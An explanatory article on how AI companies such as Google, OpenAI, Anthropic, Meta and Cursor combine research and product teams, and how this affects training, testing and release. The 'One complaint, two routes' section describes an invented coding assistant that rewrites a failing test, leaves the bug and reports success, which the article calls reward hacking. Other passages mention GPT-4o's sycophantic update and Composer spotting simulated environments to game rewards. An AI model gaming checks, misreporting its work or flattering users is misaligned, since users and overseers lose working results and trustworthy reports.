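# Combining research and product teams in AI companies: effects on model improvement, testing and release

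## What does it mean to combine research and product teams?

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have research teams and product teams. A research team designs and trains a model and decides what its next version should learn. A product team builds, runs and sells products that use the model, such as a chat app or a coding tool. The two teams can work separately, with one finishing a model and the other finding a use for it. Combining them can mean that they share a boss, targets, user data or decisions about what to release and when. AI companies have been moving in this direction.

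Executives who favour combining research and product teams claim that shipping products makes models improve faster, because users run into failures that researchers would not think to look for. Combining the teams may also make testing and release less careful. People who need a product to launch have a reason to interpret an ambiguous test result favourably, and in a combined organisation they may also run the test or decide how to act on the result.

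In October 2024, Google moved the team behind its Gemini chat app into its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. That day, chief executive Sundar Pichai predicted in Google's *The AI opportunity* that bringing the teams together would improve feedback loops, get new models into the app quickly and make the later stages of training more efficient. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Gemini's leaders, made a stronger claim in a 2026 conversation published by The Transcript Desk as *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*. He said a company cannot push the frontier at all without integrating its research into products.

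### From training run to release

GPT-4o, which OpenAI put into ChatGPT in May 2024, is a good example because the company later had to explain publicly how it trains and approves updates to that model. It published the explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), after releasing an update that flattered users and withdrawing it within days.

The first stage is pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text from an enormous quantity of it. The research team makes almost all the decisions at this stage, including what data to use, how large the model should be and how much computing to use. The result is a base model, which can continue a passage of writing but has no consistent way of answering questions. It may be some time before a base model becomes a product. The first ChatGPT was built from a model that finished training in early 2022, according to OpenAI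 (2022), and was released to the public at the end of November.

Post-training shapes how the base model responds. OpenAI first trains the model to imitate good responses written by people or existing models, then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a prompt, each response receives a score, called the reward signal, and OpenAI adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. For the first ChatGPT, human trainers ranked alternative replies to the same message, and OpenAI used the rankings to build a second model to score responses. By 2025, the company was combining reward signals from many sources. Some measured whether an answer was correct, safe or consistent with OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, and another measured whether users liked it.

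A model's behaviour depends on which training signals are used and how much weight each one gets, so whoever sets the weights has a large influence on the model. This is normally the research team, but the product team has the evidence about what users like. The relationship between the two teams therefore starts to matter well before any launch.

A promising checkpoint, which is a copy of the model saved at one point in its training, becomes a candidate for release. It usually combines many small changes that researchers had tried one at a time. Before any user sees the candidate, it goes through offline evaluation, in which it attempts fixed sets of tasks in areas such as mathematics, coding and conversation. OpenAI treats the scores as a stand-in for usefulness. Because a model can score well and still feel wrong, experienced staff also spend hours talking to the candidate in what OpenAI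 calls "vibe checks".

Safety evaluations test whether a model could cause harm or help someone else cause it. Some are launch-blocking, meaning a bad result stops the release until somebody fixes the problem, while others only provide information. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI's blocking tests dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user. The company also measured how often its models made things up or deceived people, but it used those results more to track progress than to block releases. It later promised to let such problems block a launch. When a company lists its tests, it matters which ones can block a launch, because a result that nobody has to act on provides little protection.

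The next stage is the A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new version while the rest keep the old one. The company compares the two groups' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between side-by-side answers, and patterns of use. The product team has the most influence at this stage because the test runs in its product and on its users. A forum essay, *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, argues that a company that picks its updates this way will end up selecting for models that keep people coming back, even if nobody intends it. The essay proposes some measurements but doesn't show how large this risk is.

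Someone must then approve the release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its published rules on which dangers it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold, sets out who decides for the gravest risks. An internal Safety Advisory Group, whose members the leadership appoints for one-year terms, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or a person the chief executive names, makes the go/no-go decision and can do so without the group. The board can reverse that decision. This process concerns severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A change in a chatbot's personality falls far short of that definition.

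A safety evaluation can also set conditions on a release. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI judged that Astra was its first model to meet the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity and that it needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI was by then rewriting the framework, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), so the April 2025 text is a better guide to the design of the process than to its current details.

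Companies usually keep changing a model after they release it. In GPT-4o's first year in ChatGPT, OpenAI made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness, each involving new post-training. A company that updates a model this often has to decide many times a year whether to release a change, and most of those changes look minor.

### Handoff and integrated arrangements

In a handoff arrangement, the research team finishes a model and passes it to a separate product organisation. DeepMind (2022) profiled Gemma Jennings, a product manager whose team brought the laboratory's technology into Google products such as Maps and Search. Jennings described her job as being "a bridge between the two organisations", the laboratory and Google's product business.

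Combined research and product teams share leadership, goals, data or release decisions. *The Model Eats the Scaffolding*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with two DeepMind staff, describes how the lab once shipped models and left product teams to work out how to use them, but now also supplies the harness, the software around a model that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks.

A company can combine any of the four in that definition without the others, and people who argue about integration often have different ones in mind.

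The reporting line is the most visible sign that research and product teams are combined. Every company's chief executive is responsible for both research and revenue, so it is more useful to know the lowest level at which one person is responsible for both. Shared goals and metrics are harder to see from outside. A product team typically tracks engagement metrics, which measure how much people use the product, such as the share of users who return each day. A research team can keep its own director and still adopt that share as a target. The two teams then have the same incentives, even though the organisation chart shows them as separate.

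Companies can share user data between research and product teams without reorganizing them. Google collects feedback and studies usage logs to improve both its models and its products, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). Sharing data this way requires engineers and a privacy policy more than a merger. Release decisions can also stay separate after the teams merge. The Gemini app team has been part of DeepMind since 2024, yet Google still describes separate launch processes, in which a DeepMind forum approves new models and applications go through their own reviews.

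The claim that combining teams speeds up improvement rests mainly on shared data and short lines of communication, while the worry about carelessness has more to do with shared targets and who decides on release. If that is right, a company could in principle get most of the benefit and avoid much of the danger by adopting only the first two, though this depends heavily on how easily the four can be separated in practice.

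### One complaint, two routes

A customer asks Tern, an invented coding assistant, to repair a program that fails an automatic test. Tern rewrites the test so that the program passes, leaves the bug in place and reports success. The customer finds out a week later and writes to the company.

Under a handoff arrangement, the complaint goes to the product team, which cannot retrain the model. The product team can add a line to the instructions sent with every request, telling Tern to leave tests alone, and it can build a filter that flags any edit to a test file. Both help somewhat. It also sends a request to the research team, which sees a one-line summary instead of the session itself. The research team is halfway through training a model whose goals it settled months ago, so it adds the request to a list. The next model may or may not have the same habit. The product team tries it out and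 can keep the old model if the new one is worse, which is a real check on the research team's work.

When research and product teams are combined, a researcher reads the complaint the same week, finds the session and several hundred like it, and turns them into an offline evaluation. The team soon finds the cause. Training had rewarded any change that made the tests pass, and rewriting a test was often the easiest way to do that. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure. The team adds a penalty for unrequested edits to tests, and within weeks it has a new checkpoint ready for an A/B test.

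The repaired version of Tern does badly on the measure that research and product now share, which is accepted changes per customer. It reports more often that it could not fix a bug, so customers accept fewer of its changes. The manager who decides on release is responsible for that number. Although the complaint reached the right people in days, the old version may therefore stay in service.

Changing a single element changes the outcome. If the person who decides on the release isn't accountable for accepted changes, the repaired version has a much better chance of being released. If the teams share only data, the researcher finds the cause just as quickly, but nobody is required to fix it quickly.

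### From research preview to business

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". It said it wanted to get users' feedback and learn the system's strengths and weaknesses, and it ran a contest with prizes of up to $500 in credits for useful reports. Sam Altman, the chief executive, called the release "very much a research release" in a launch-day thread reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025). Greg Brockman, the company's president, told Forbes that nobody at the company had been "that enamored" of ChatGPT.

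Before ChatGPT launched, OpenAI staff bet on how many people would try it in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to a press account that Willison (2023) quoted. It passed one million in five days. According to the same account, many employees who were not directly involved, including some in safety functions, did not realise that it had launched. Since this was a free demonstration with low expectations, commercial pressure cannot be the only reason that safety staff get left out of a release.

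The business came later. By July 2026 ChatGPT had close to one billion weekly users, a number OpenAI had meant to reach by the end of 2025 (Hess, *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*, 2026). In November Adam Fry, who heads OpenAI's consumer products, put the figure at 1.2 billion, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (IT之家, 2026). Third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, and the company was still far from making a profit (Dina, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, 2026).

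In 2022 OpenAI's aim was to get feedback, and it would have lost little else by delaying a month. Now the users who provide that feedback also provide the income of a company that is losing money. Researchers can learn far more from these users than from any laboratory test, but delaying a release loses income, and a fault that testing misses can reach a billion people within days. Altman and Brockman addressed both sides of this in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026). They wrote that from a commercial perspective "competition drives progress", but the statement's purpose was to propose shared safety standards for the competing companies.

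## How have AI companies arranged research and product?

Google has the fullest public record of combining research and product teams, because its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, publishes many of the staff notes announcing reorganisations. Between 2023 and 2026, the company moved model training, the Gemini app and its developer tools into one organisation, a few teams at a time. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept separate product organisations, and Meta has mostly divided its AI staff into smaller groups.

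### Google before the mergers

Google mixed research with product work long before it had a chatbot. *Google's Hybrid Approach to Research* (Spector, Norvig and Petrov, 2012), written while all three worked at the company, describes teams that explored a research idea, wrote production-quality code for it from the first day, and then helped run the resulting service. Teams rarely built elaborate prototypes, because doing so would have delayed improvements for users. Google aimed to eliminate technology transfer, the step in which a laboratory hands its results to engineers, which had caused trouble at other companies.

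How much research and product work mixed depended on the project. The engineers who built MapReduce, a system for processing data on many machines at once, did original research because their work required it. The research group created and then operated Google Translate. Other projects involved an ordinary handoff, as when YouTube's engineers turned the researchers' methods for recognising audio and video clips into a product. Work on YouTube recommendations started with engineers and moved to a research team that could try a different and perhaps deeper method.

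Spector and colleagues acknowledged that this arrangement had drawbacks. Researchers who sit close to a product are easily drawn into its daily business and can miss new developments, and the arrangement probably favours small improvements. They likened it to hill climbing, in which each step has to lead upwards, and admitted that it might fail if progress required large leaps in very different directions. Google supported some bolder projects, including self-driving cars, partly for this reason. Their paper is a good guide to how Google worked, but it is weak evidence that Google's approach worked better than others because they did not compare Google with other companies.

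Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014. Alba and Love reported in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (2023) that people inside Google typically saw it as a group whose ideas might have no direct use in products. Google's parent company, Alphabet, counted DeepMind's costs under "Other Bets", a category for investments with less immediate impact, until the start of 2023. It then moved them into its corporate costs because other parts of the business were using DeepMind's technology.

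### Google from 2023 to 2025

In April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared, Google merged DeepMind with Brain, the AI team inside Google Research. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, became chief executive of the combined laboratory, Google DeepMind. Jeff Dean, who had led Google's AI research, became chief scientist and reported to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, but no longer managed large teams. James Manyika, another executive, took over the rest of Google Research.

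Pichai and Hassabis, in *Google DeepMind*, told staff that one focused team backed by Google's computing power would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis (2023) wrote that the laboratory had to work faster, collaborate more closely and simplify how it made decisions. The merger combined two research groups and left Google's products outside, but Hassabis brought a vice president of product, Eli Collins, into the laboratory's leadership.

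A year later Google moved the remaining model-building teams in Google Research into DeepMind. Pichai wrote in *Building for our AI future* that it was simpler to concentrate the training of large models, which uses a great deal of computing, in one place, and that product divisions would have a single place to get models. Google Research kept quantum computing, basic work on algorithms and machine learning, and applied science.

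The 2024 change simplified Google's handoff arrangement but did not end it, since DeepMind still built the models and passed them to other divisions. Google also deliberately left a large group of researchers outside the work on Gemini.

In October 2024, the Gemini app team became the first big product team to join DeepMind, under Hassabis. It had been part of the division that runs Search and advertising. Pichai predicted that the move would improve feedback loops, post-training and deployment. Through feedback loops, researchers learn how people use the app. They need this information most during post-training, before the finished model is deployed to users.

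In the same note, Google moved the teams that made its older Assistant for phones and homes to the hardware division, to put them closer to the devices they were building for. Pichai apparently placed each team with the part of the company its work depended on most, rather than following a general rule that product teams belong with the people who train models.

In January 2025 DeepMind also took in the teams behind AI Studio, where developers try out Gemini, and the Gemini API, which lets their software use the model. Logan Kilpatrick, the product lead for AI Studio, wrote that the move would "accelerate the research to developer pipeline", according to Neowin's *More teams are merging into Google DeepMind*.

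Kilpatrick expanded on this in a talk that June, which the conference organiser, AI Engineer, published with a transcript as *A year of Gemini progress + what comes next* (2025). Kilpatrick said that Google first gave DeepMind the job of building models and delivering them to the rest of the company, in addition to doing basic research, and then brought in the product teams. Kilpatrick also said that working beside the researchers made it possible to "be on the frontier with them" and that the collaboration worked incredibly well, but gave no measurements to support this.

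After the merger, the Gemini app, the models and the developer tools each still had their own lead. In the same talk, Kilpatrick asked the audience to send complaints about the app to Josh Woodward, who ran it, and comments on the models to Tulsee Doshi.

Search, Gmail and most of Google's other products remained outside DeepMind, so in June 2025 Pichai created the post of chief AI architect and gave it to Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer. Pichai said the aim was "more seamless integration, faster iteration, and greater efficiency". Albergotti (2025), in *Google names new chief AI architect to advance developments*, explained that Google created the post because its models had been improving faster than its products. Kavukcuoglu had already begun telling people around the company what future models would probably be able to do, so that they could plan products in advance.

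This arrangement is much looser than a merger. The Search team kept its managers and its own goals, but gained early information and a senior executive with a duty to help. Kavukcuoglu answered to Pichai as chief AI architect and to Hassabis as DeepMind's chief technology officer, Babu and Cai reported for Reuters.

### Google in August 2026

On 5 August 2026 Google put Kavukcuoglu in charge of DeepMind. *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, by Pichai and Hassabis, lists his new responsibilities as Gemini model development, frontier AI research, the Gemini app and the developer teams. Kavukcuoglu reports to Pichai and is still chief AI architect. Hassabis became DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Pichai wrote that Google had to speed up its work and stay focused on the frontier, and that Hassabis would be free to concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI) and science.

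The change was less abrupt than it looked. One person below Pichai, Hassabis, had already been responsible for both the research and the app since October 2024. Kavukcuoglu had also been doing much of the job, because Hassabis had spent about a year handing over the running of Gemini and consumer AI strategy, according to *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026).

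DeepMind no longer has its own chief executive, and Kavukcuoglu no longer answers to Hassabis (Constantin, 2026, *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*). One executive is now responsible for training the models, for the products DeepMind runs and for getting the models into everyone else's products.

People gave different explanations for the reshuffle. Hassabis wrote that he wanted time for the big picture, and two people familiar with his thinking told Albergotti that nobody had forced the move. Cai (2026), in *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, interviewed seven people who knew about Gemini's development and emphasized commercial motives more. Cai described the change as further reducing DeepMind's autonomy, part of Google's long effort to use its AI in more of its software and make more money from it. Several nontechnical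 teams were to leave DeepMind for corporate Google. Leaders in the cloud business, which competes with DeepMind for Google's limited supply of AI chips, expected fewer disputes over the chips under Kavukcuoglu. The explanations are compatible, because Hassabis may have been glad to give up a job that Google wanted done differently.

Some of DeepMind's engineers disliked the direction. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that three of them said Google was partly absorbing the laboratory, and that one called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". Google replied that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and autonomy in research.

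One engineer criticized Google's priorities, saying that in the summer of 2025 the company was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat, and neglected coding while its rivals pulled ahead. Spector and colleagues had described a similar risk in 2012, that people close to existing products might miss something new. One anonymous account is weak evidence, and a laboratory with no products might have made the same mistake. But supporters of integration should take the objection seriously, because it concerns the speed of progress, which they say integration improves.

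### OpenAI

OpenAI has put its products and most of its business under one executive while keeping research under another. Greg Brockman, the president, took over product in April 2026, when Fidji Simo, who ran the applications business, went on medical leave. In May, OpenAI combined ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its developer API in a single product organisation. Simo stepped down in July and OpenAI did not plan to hire a replacement, according to PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo's Departure* (2026), which relayed reporting by CNBC.

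By late August, Brockman's role had grown to include what OpenAI calls "scaling", which is nearly all of its commercial operation (Parekh, 2026, *OpenAI Consolidates under Brockman, pre-IPO*, summarizing an article in The Verge). He reports only to Sam Altman, the chief executive. Parekh saw the change as typical housekeeping before a company sells shares to the public, since it removes layers of decision-making and some expensive salaries. On that reading, it had little to do with improving models.

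Research has its own reporting line, under Mark Chen, the chief research officer. In November 2026, OpenAI also separated research from applied work in robotics by breaking up its stand-alone robotics team. The researchers joined Chen's main research team, while the applied robotics and hardware staff went to Brockman's organisation, as Shao reported in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (2026).

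OpenAI's reason was technical. At the start of the year, its researchers had expected to base robotics on models like Sora, its video generator, which needs some representation of how the physical world behaves. They then found that they could apply general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Astra, directly to robots. If the same model can write code and move a robot arm, robotics researchers have less reason to train their own model and more reason to help improve the shared one. OpenAI said the move would speed up its work on robots. Money may also have been a reason, because the company was making heavy losses and Altman had told staff to give up "side quests".

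When OpenAI combined its robotics researchers with other researchers, it separated them from the people building robots. A company that relies on one general model may often have to choose whether researchers in a given area sit with the team that trains the model or the team that builds the product, because moving them closer to one takes them further from the other.

OpenAI's research and product teams have not shared a manager below the top of the company, but product concerns have still entered its training. Users' ratings were among the reward signals for GPT-4o, so the two sides shared data and, to some extent, a goal.

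### Anthropic

Anthropic divides its product work by how mature a product is. In January 2026 it expanded Labs, a team that builds experimental products around the newest capabilities of its Claude models. Anthropic's *Introducing Labs* describes how Labs staff experiment with these capabilities and test unpolished versions with early users, after which the Product organisation scales up the ones that work into products customers can rely on.

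Mike Krieger, who had been Anthropic's chief product officer for two years, moved to Labs to work with Ben Mann. Ami Vora took over the Product organisation, in partnership with the chief technology officer, Rahul Patil. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said that "the speed of advancement in AI" required a different way of building and organising. A new model can make possible a product that would not have worked a few months earlier, and a team busy keeping existing products reliable for large customers may be slow to notice.

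Anthropic's main example is Claude Code, its tool for programmers, which went from a research preview to a billion-dollar product in six months. Claude Code also led to Cowork, which Anthropic released as a research preview the day before it announced the expansion of Labs. Cowork uses the same underlying technology, but it is for people who do not program and want to hand over jobs such as organising files or drafting documents.

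In 2022, OpenAI used the label "research preview" for a single demonstration, ChatGPT, whereas Anthropic uses previews as a regular stage of product development. The label warns users to expect faults, which makes it easier to release something early and learn from it. Claude Code's rise shows that a preview can quickly become a product a company depends on for income.

Labs therefore brings product builders closer to new models, but Anthropic did not say that it had put model training and products under one manager. It also did not explain how the faults that early users find reach the people who train Claude. Those users' reactions help Anthropic decide which products to keep, but they could improve the next model only if the research team gets them in a usable form.

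### Meta and xAI

Meta reorganised its AI staff twice in 2025, dividing them into separate teams each time. In May, chief product officer Chris Cox split one large organisation in two. Connor Hayes led the AI products team, which was responsible for the Meta AI assistant and the AI features in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Ahmad Al-Dahle and Amir Frenkel led AGI Foundations, which worked on the Llama models. FAIR, Meta's fundamental research laboratory, stayed separate from both, though one of its teams moved to AGI Foundations.

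Cox wrote in a memo, quoted in Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google*, that the structure would give each group "more ownership" and minimize dependencies between teams. Meta hoped that smaller teams would develop products faster. It had reorganized its AI teams in 2023 for much the same reason.

The new structure lasted about three months. In August, Meta dissolved AGI Foundations and split its AI group into four teams under Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer, according to Outlook Business' *Meta Splits AI Group into Four Teams to “Accelerate” Push Toward Superintelligence*, which drew on a Bloomberg story. Wang himself led TBD Lab, which was responsible for the large language models. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, led the products and applied research team, which was to put models and research results into consumer products. FAIR continued long-term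 research under Robert Fergus, and a fourth team under Aparna Ramani ran the computing infrastructure. Wang wrote in a memo that the aim was to "accelerate" the pursuit of superintelligence.

In the August structure, TBD Lab makes the models and hands them off to Friedman's team, which turns them into products. Wang is responsible for both teams and can settle disputes between them. Friedman's team also has its own applied researchers, so it has some ability to adapt the models it receives.

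xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, organised itself largely by product when it restructured in February 2026. It set up separate teams for its Grok chatbot, for coding, for generating images and video, and for a project to automate office work. Musk also said that the purpose was to work faster.

### Merging and splitting for speed

Google merged teams and Meta split them, and both companies said that the change would make them faster. Both may have been right, because work in large companies is delayed for different reasons. If one team has to wait for another with different priorities, a merger can help by giving both the same boss. A split can help when an organisation decides slowly because too many people are involved in each decision.

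Google also started with two research groups working on similar problems and a chat app in another division, while Meta had one large AI organisation whose parts Cox thought depended on each other too much. A merger would have done little to solve the problem Cox described at Meta, and Google would have solved little by separating DeepMind further from the Gemini app.

An executive's promise of speed is therefore poor evidence for either arrangement. Pichai wrote in 2024 that merging Brain with DeepMind had helped accelerate Gemini, but did not say by how much or how Google could tell. Google also merged its laboratories when it was behind ChatGPT and changed DeepMind's leadership when it was behind Anthropic and OpenAI. One DeepMind engineer told Nolan that Google usually responds to underperformance with "a huge reorg", along with moving computing power and changing priorities. If a model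 improves after these changes, it is hard to say how much the new reporting lines contributed.

### Laboratories without products

A few researchers have instead founded companies meant to keep research separate from product work. The clearest case is Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024. It planned to release nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, so that product cycles would not distract its staff and short-term commercial pressure would not affect its safety work.

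Under that plan, the company has no users to learn from, so it gives up the main advantage that supporters of integration claim. Sutskever seems to have recognized this drawback. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that the company might change course, partly because development could take a long time and partly because there is value in people seeing powerful AI at work in the world.

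Dean left Google in August 2026 to start Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. The company aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Dean told the New York Times that working outside a public company leaves room for decisions that are not purely in the company's financial interest (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Dean and Ghemawat had earlier written the original paper on MapReduce, one of the best-known results of Google's practice of doing research inside product teams.

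Discovery Loop still has commercial ties, since Alphabet is a founding investor and will supply its cloud computing. Research on this scale is expensive, and a laboratory without customers depends heavily on its investors, who may eventually want products too. A partial alternative is for a large company to fund a research group that has no product to ship, as Meta does with FAIR and Google does to some extent with Google Research. Such a group similarly depends on its parent company's willingness to keep funding work that may not lead to products.

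### What each company has combined

In the table, "not stated" means that the company's announcement, or the press report of it, did not cover the point.

| Company | Leadership | Goals | User data | Release decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (August 2026) | Combined under Kavukcuoglu for the models, the Gemini app and developer tools; Search and most other products are separate | Not stated | Shared | Separate reviews for models and for applications |
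| OpenAI (November 2026) | Separate: research under Chen, products under Brockman | Partly shared: users' ratings were a reward signal for GPT-4o | Shared | The chief executive decides on the gravest risks, under the 2025 rules |
| Anthropic (January 2026) | Separate Product organisation, with Labs for experimental products | Not stated | Early users test experimental products; use in training not stated | Not stated |
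| Meta (August 2025) | Separate research and product teams, all under Wang | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

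## How does use of a product become training signal?

People who use an AI product leave evidence of how well the model did. A few rate its answers. Most just carry on working, but they also provide evidence when they keep the code it wrote, delete it, or ask again in different words. To train on this evidence, a company has to record it, convert it into rewards or examples, and then update the model.

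Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, has described a system that turns use of its product into training signal several times a day. Cursor was independent when it built the system. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August, according to Cursor (2026).

### Cursor's five-hour loop

Composer is Cursor's own coding model. A user describes a change, and Composer reads files, runs commands and edits the code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) explains how Cursor trains Composer on its users' reactions.

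The cycle starts when Cursor puts a checkpoint into the product. Software in the editor records how users respond to it. Cursor collects billions of tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes, and its data pipelines turn these interactions into rewards. The training code then calculates how to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.

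The resulting checkpoint may be worse than the old one in unexpected ways, so Cursor runs it through offline evaluations, including CursorBench, its own benchmark of software engineering tasks. If nothing has become significantly worse, Cursor deploys it and starts the cycle again. Each cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release an improved Composer more than once a day.

A loop this fast needs the editor, data pipelines, training code and release system to work together, and a delay in any of them slows the whole loop. If a separate product organisation took a week to approve each checkpoint, the loop would take at least a week, however quickly the researchers worked.

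Cursor did not need to control every stage of training Composer 2. It started from Kimi K2.5, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot had released for anyone to download, and integrated research with product only in the later stages. Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that starting from an existing model let Cursor get something useful to its users much sooner.

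### Turning a keystroke into a reward

Cursor first used this method on Tab, a smaller model that predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so Cursor has a lot of data on which suggestions people want. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) gives a simplified version of the reward.

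Suppose Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only if the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. Tab gets a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25. Tab should therefore show a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance, which has an average reward of 0.15, but not one with a 10% chance, which has an average reward of −0.15.

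The model doesn't have to be told p, because training rewards it for behaving as though it had a good estimate of p. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and the possibility of moving to another part of the code to suggest more.

Cursor could instead have filtered the model's suggestions without changing the model. GitHub Copilot, a competing product, had a filter in 2022 that scored each suggestion using 11 facts about the situation and hid those that scored below 15%. A product team can build a filter without retraining the model, so companies with a handoff arrangement can do this too. Cursor preferred to change Tab itself because the model already represents the code in far more detail than a small filter can.

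The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The total number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), but the model interrupted programmers less often.

### Why the data has to be fresh

Cursor releases checkpoints so often partly because its training method works best on data from the model it is training, which researchers call on-policy data. Let π(a|s) be the probability that the model takes action a in situation s, and let R be the reward that follows. According to the policy gradient theorem, the direction in which to adjust the weights is the average of R × ∇log π(a|s). The term ∇log π(a|s) is the adjustment that would make the action more likely, and R determines how strongly to apply it and whether to reverse it.

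The average has to cover actions chosen by the current model. After a single update, the old records come from a slightly different model. Cursor can get fresh records only by releasing the new model to users.

One reason Cursor gives for avoiding old data is that it makes training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. As an invented example, suppose a coding model rarely asks its user questions, but the ones it asks are good and please the user. Training on those records makes questions more common. If the company keeps training on the same records, it will keep pushing the model to ask more, even after the model has begun to ask about everything and users have become annoyed. The old records don't show this annoyance because the old model never caused it.

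In 2025, Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a Tab checkpoint and gather data for the next step. Composer's cycle is longer but still keeps the data fully or almost fully on-policy. The rewards are still noisy, and Cursor needs large batches of interactions to make progress.

Keeping training data fresh also costs money, and companies accept some staleness when computing time matters more. Dmytro Dzhulgakov, whose company Fireworks supplied infrastructure for Composer 2, told Sequoia Capital that a practice session in simulated training can last five to ten minutes or longer, and that the model's weights may change before it ends. Waiting for every session to finish would keep the data fresh but leave half the hardware idle. Cursor and Fireworks accepted slightly stale data, which Dzhulgakov thought might reduce efficiency by a few percent but save far more. They limited the delay by sending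 only the changed weights to computers elsewhere, which made each transfer perhaps 20 times smaller.

### Why simulated users fall short

Most of a coding model's reinforcement learning takes place in simulated environments. This works well because a computer is fairly easy to simulate, but the person giving the instructions is much harder. A company can have another AI model play the user, though any errors in that model's behavior will affect the training.

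*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan et al., 2026) found that simulated users gave much better feedback than real ones. An AI model judged whether the feedback was relevant and specific, identified a problem and gave the model receiving it something to act on. Feedback from simulated users met all these criteria in 97% of tasks, compared with 50.4% for real users, and the gap was nearly as large after adjusting for differences in the tasks. A model trained only on simulated feedback is probably poorly prepared for vague replies such as "no, that's not it".

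The model may also behave differently in a simulation. Cassano said that Composer can sometimes detect a fake environment and will then try tricks that raise its reward. This is one reason Cursor tries to make its training environments as similar as possible to a user's computer.

A company that owns both the product and the model can train the model in the product itself, an advantage that does not depend on collecting user data. According to AI Engineer, Cursor was building a service that runs its coding agent on remote machines, and it used the same infrastructure for training. Its researchers therefore did not have to build an imitation of the product.

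Real use has not replaced simulation. For Composer 2.5, released later in 2026, Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2, mainly to train on harder ones, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. Product use only shows a company how its model does on the work users bring to it, which may not include the work the company wants the next model to do.

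### What the A/B test found and how much traffic it needed

Cursor tested Composer 1.5 on users who let the editor choose a model. With real-time training, the model's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer follow-up messages expressing dissatisfaction. Response latency fell by 10.3%.

These improvements are modest, and Cursor did not publish the number of users, the length of the test or any margins of error. The results may also overlap, since people who get an answer sooner may complain less even if the answer is no better. An edit can also stay in the code because nobody has noticed what is wrong with it.

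Differences this small are hard to detect without a lot of traffic. A common rule of thumb is that each arm of an A/B test needs n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/δ² observations, where p is the usual success rate and δ is the difference to detect. The 16 comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ.

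Cursor has not said how often users normally keep Composer's edits, so this example assumes 70%. A relative gain of 2.28% would raise that to about 71.6%, which makes δ about 0.016. The numerator of the formula is 16 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 3.36, and dividing it by δ² gives about 13,200 observations in each arm, or 26,400 in total.

A product whose users receive 50,000 edits a day would collect about 26,500 edits in 13 hours. A product with 500 edits a day would take 53 days, by which time Cursor could have trained around 250 more checkpoints. Detecting a change in a rarer event takes more data. If one message in ten normally expresses dissatisfaction, detecting a 3.13% relative fall in that rate would take about 147,000 observations in each arm of the test.

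The formula also treats every observation as independent. Somebody who dislikes Composer's style may reject 50 edits in a row, and those rejections are much less informative than one each from 50 people. A real test therefore needs more data than the formula implies.

Because the formula divides by the square of δ, detecting a gain one tenth as large takes 100 times as many observations, or about 1.3 million per arm in the first example. A single five-hour update probably improves Composer by much less than 2.28%. Even with its many users, Cursor may therefore not be able to tell from user behaviour whether a checkpoint is better than the last, which makes the offline evaluations before each release more important.

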